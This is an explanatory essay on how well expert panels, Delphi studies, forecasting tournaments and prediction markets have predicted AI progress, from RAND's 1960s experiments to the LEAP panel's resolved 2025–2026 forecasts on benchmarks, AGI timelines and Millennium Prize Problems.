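One date cannot confirm or refute a pattern in 95 predictions, and this one hides the spread of the panel's answers. The quartile range was 1984 to 2000, or 20 to 36 years ahead, and a quarter of the panel chose dates 20 to 26 years away, a range mostly inside the band. The 19 respondents' answers shouldn't be counted separately either, because they were no longer independent after several rounds of feedback.

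The panel's forecasts also varied rather than defaulting to "twenty years". It put automatic decision-making in management and planning 15 years ahead, and a direct link between brain and computer 46 years ahead. The item closest to human-level AI was the original one, about the most significant intelligence on earth. A dataset of dates would have left out everyone who answered "never" to it.

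## How does pooled expert judgment compare with tournaments and prediction markets?

The RAND panel's forecast of a high-IQ machine took decades to prove wrong, which is far too slow for testing a method. Researchers who wanted to test Delphi sooner used questions whose answers they already had, or would have within months. Others tested prediction markets and forecasting tournaments the same way. Since 2025, enough short-range questions about AI have been resolved to compare forecasters on that subject.

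### RAND tests its own method

In 1968 RAND began a series of experiments in which students estimated figures they were unlikely to know, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. In one experiment, described in *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969), ten graduate students worked in two groups of five. On each of twenty questions, one group discussed the answer face to face, while the other filled in questionnaires over four rounds and saw the median and quartiles of its answers between rounds. The questionnaire group was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion group on 7. Twenty coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about one time in four, so the result proves little by itself.

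In a second experiment, 23 people answered alone, saw the group's figures, answered again, and then discussed the questions in groups of two or three. The group's median improved on 8 questions and worsened on 4 after feedback, then improved on 9 and worsened on 8 after discussion. Dalkey also cited a study by Campbell in which Delphi groups forecast 13 of 16 economic indices better than groups that chose their own methods, and 2 worse.

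Outperforming a committee is weak evidence for Delphi's feedback rounds, because the median of independent answers can be taken without them. Across the series, one round of feedback moved the group's median closer to the truth on 89 questions, moved it further away on 51 and left it unchanged on 80. Dalkey partly explained the improvement by noting that people who kept their first answer tended to be more accurate than those who changed. When the others moved towards the middle, the group's average shifted towards the people who had kept their answers.

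In Dalkey's experiment, exchanging reasons, a step the later AI surveys dropped, did not make the final answers measurably more accurate. One group explained its outlying answers and read a summary of the explanations, while a control group saw only figures. The almanac questions he used are a poor test of this, though, because students have little to say about topics such as telephones in Africa that would persuade each other, whereas an AI researcher may know of a result that colleagues have missed.

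In *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, Dalkey and Brown (1971) moved closer to real forecasting by asking 151 students about events up to six months ahead. They could later score 32 of the 40 questions. Feedback improved 45 group answers, worsened 14 and left 69 unchanged, but the gain in accuracy was small. In the groups that gave single-number estimates, a typical answer was wrong by a factor of about 2.7 before feedback and 2.6 after it.

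Meanwhile the students' answers drew much closer together. On 29 of the 32 questions, the error grew relative to the spread, which Dalkey and Brown called overconvergence. The narrower range was a misleading sign of accuracy, which is a reason to be wary of the convergence in the 1964 panels too.

### Sackman's attack and the replies

RAND also published the best-known attack on Delphi, Harold Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and judged the method by professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. He objected that organisers had no consistent definition of an expert, asked vague questions and accepted snap judgements on complex issues. He argued that the opinions of experts and laypeople were in many cases indistinguishable, and described the convergence of answers as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He wanted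 companies and governments to drop Delphi until somebody had validated it experimentally.

Defenders replied in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 1975. Peter Goldschmidt accepted that people had run many Delphi studies badly, but argued that this did not discredit the method. Joseph Coates defended it as a last resort for problems too complex for any adequate model.

Sackman's critique was open to both replies because he conceded that he had suggested but not proved that most Delphi results were unreliable, and he did not compare Delphi systematically with other forecasting techniques. His demand for validation is harder to answer, and it applies equally to a single-round survey in which respondents give a date decades away.

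### Rewarding people for being right

A Delphi panellist usually loses nothing by being wrong. In a forecasting tournament, the organisers score every forecast, often with the Brier score. If someone states a probability *q* for an event but really believes it is *p*, the score they should expect is

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Lower scores are better, and the expected score is lowest when *q* = *p*. A person who thinks an event is 20% likely expects a score of 0.16 if they forecast 20%, 0.20 if they forecast 0% and 0.25 if they forecast 50%. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting what they believe, at least if rewards follow the score. A prize for first place alone can undermine this incentive, because a contestant may need an extreme forecast to beat everyone else.

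Prediction markets instead let people profit from their forecasts. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and costs 30 cents, someone who thinks the event is 50% likely expects to gain 20 cents by buying it. Such purchases raise the price, so it comes to reflect what traders know and how much they will stake on it.

In the laboratory, markets have not clearly beaten Delphi. Andreas Graefe and the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong (2011), in *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets on an Estimation Task*, asked 227 people ten factual questions whose answers were percentages. Overall, the methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Compared with face-to-face meetings, Delphi did better on two questions and equally well on eight, while markets did better on none and worse on three. The task gave markets little opportunity to outperform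 the other methods, because no participant had special information.

In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues reported a much larger comparison, with more than 2,400 people and 261 geopolitical events. They randomly assigned people to trade in a market or to state probabilities and receive Brier scores. Market prices were more accurate than a plain average of the stated probabilities. But polls of forecasters working in teams beat the market once the researchers favoured recent forecasts, gave more weight to forecasters with good records and recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions.

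The organisers could check the outcomes of all those events before the contest ended. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Forecasting the arrival of human-level AI raises the same difficulties.

Prediction markets also have a problem with distant dates. Suppose a contract bought in 2026 costs 50 cents and pays $1 in 2050 if AGI exists by then, and a trader thinks the true probability is 60%. The expected gain is 20%, or less than 0.8% a year over 24 years. The trader would do better with a savings account, so the price can stay wrong. If the contract defines AGI loosely, traders also have to bet on how a judge will interpret the definition.

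### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament combined Delphi's repeated answers and exchange of reasons with teams and scoring. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were experts in the subjects covered, and the rest were superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate in earlier tournaments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of deliberation, with incentives both to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

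By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

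Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened, and the resulting Brier score if each outcome counts as a yes/no event.

| Outcome | Experts | Brier score | Superforecasters | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 0.62 | 9.3% | 0.82 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 0.56 | 7.2% | 0.86 |
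| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 0.32 | 20.1% | 0.64 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Average | 24.6% | 0.58 | 9.7% | 0.82 |

For MATH, the experts' score is (1 − 0.214)² = 0.62 and the superforecasters' is (1 − 0.093)² = 0.82. A forecast of 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The four results are not independent tests, however, because they all reflect rapid progress in language models.

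By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. The superforecasters were also closer on how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Their expectation of less change made them less accurate than the experts on AI but more accurate on climate technology, which may partly explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

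Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the mix of questions, many of which were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. Pooling therefore mattered much more than whether the participants were experts or superforecasters.

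People's accuracy on the 38 questions barely correlated with their estimates of long-term risk, so the results give little help in deciding whom to trust about the distant future. One question still open is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists by 2030. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Naming a judge makes the question scorable, but forecasters then have to predict Bostrom's opinion as well as the technology.

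### A panel that answers every month

The tournament's debates generally did not resolve disagreements, and the institute dropped them from its next project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Each monthly survey has five or six questions. Panellists give written reasons for their forecasts and can win prizes for accuracy.

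Panellists answer alone, without a round of feedback and revision. But once the institute reports the results, they can compare their forecasts with everyone else's. If the institute repeats a question, the published results can act as controlled feedback.

It first did so in spring 2026, with a question about how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. The scale runs up to 10, with electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups roughly halved. Nine months of AI news or exposure to the experts' views could explain why the superforecasters moved closer. Panellists had access to both, so the averages can't show how much each contributed.

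Another question caused a dispute about what the panel had forecast. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would say at the end of 2030 that each description best matched events. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues originally reported as the probability of that scenario. Critics pointed out that the panellists had predicted a share of votes, not a probability.

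Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress is 30% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10% = 34%, which is higher than the panellist's own 30%. Another panellist might give the same answer because they are sure the panel will be split. The institute corrected the wording to say that experts expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking about votes because it can count them in 2030 and reward accurate forecasts, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. Asking each panellist for a probability as well would have avoided the confusion.

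### Dates for AGI

The panel's AGI forecast also depends on a future vote. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026, in which respondents estimated the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it did. The definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

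The median expert gave an 80% chance of such a vote before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both dates are earlier than they would be without that assumption. Multiplying by 80% turns the experts' conditional 50% chance by 2050 into a 40% chance, and their conditional 75% chance by 2065 into 60%. Their unconditional 50% year is therefore around 2057, although combining medians this way is only approximate.

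The superforecasters' date of 2047 for AGI matches the HLMI date in AI Impacts' 2023 survey only by coincidence, because the two questions differed. HLMI must be able to do physical work and cost less than people, which LEAP's definition of AGI does not require. Unlike LEAP, the survey also did not ask respondents to assume that HLMI would ever arrive.

Metaculus, a website where people submit probabilities and receive scores for accuracy, has produced much earlier dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed such forecasts in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction. They found that Metaculus forecasts for "weak" and "strong" AGI had moved from about fifty years away to about five years from 2025, and they put the central estimates of prediction markets in the 2030s.

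Some of the gap comes from differing definitions. The stricter Metaculus question requires demonstrations that include a long adversarial Turing test and the assembly of a model car. A system could manage all of them and still fall short of the best professionals in many occupations. Metaculus users also choose which questions to answer, so people who expect AGI soon may be overrepresented. Sarma and colleagues note that disagreement remains even among people who share a definition and look at the same data.

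### Forecasts that have come due

LEAP's shorter-term questions have begun to resolve, and several of its forecasts were much too cautious. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score almost immediately, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* acknowledges. The set had only 15 problems, so the model needed to solve five.

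The panel's forecast for mathematics gives a stronger test. In 2025 the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Mathematicians had by then solved one of the seven problems. OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents to find a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and published it in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), though mathematicians dispute who deserves credit for the method. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The maintainers of the proof-checking language Lean confirmed the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

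Now that the event is settled, the median expert's Brier scores are 0.81 for the 2027 forecast, 0.64 for 2030 and 0.16 for 2040. The panel had disagreed widely, and a quarter of the experts had given the event at least a 50% chance of happening by 2030. Because panellists wrote down their reasons, readers can also see which arguments were wrong. Some of those who gave low probabilities thought that language models could only recombine known techniques, and that a solution would require a different kind of AI.

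Forecasters on Metaculus did little better. In June 2026, months before the proofs, their median answer to *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, and they gave a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. Only 17 people had contributed. The question's terms were also stricter than LEAP's, since the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof. Alpöge guided Claude's approach, so the Riemann proof may never count on Metaculus, though it clearly meets LEAP's description.

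Two small play-money markets show how unreliable a price can be when few people trade. *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave 31% to the years 2025 to 2029, while a second market with the same title gave them 55%. The first should have given those years the larger share, because its options stopped at 2050 and the second market's ran to 2100. In a busy market with real money, traders could have profited from the mismatch until it disappeared.

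In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer who had expected faster progress than most, scored a wider set of forecasts covering 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts came closer but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and LEAP's median expert had expected 75% by 2030. Models had reached 94% by September 2026.

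Company leaders may have done well because they could see unreleased models, or because they habitually predict rapid progress and progress was rapid in this period. Eighteen months of results are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, because most of the surprises in that time were in the same direction.
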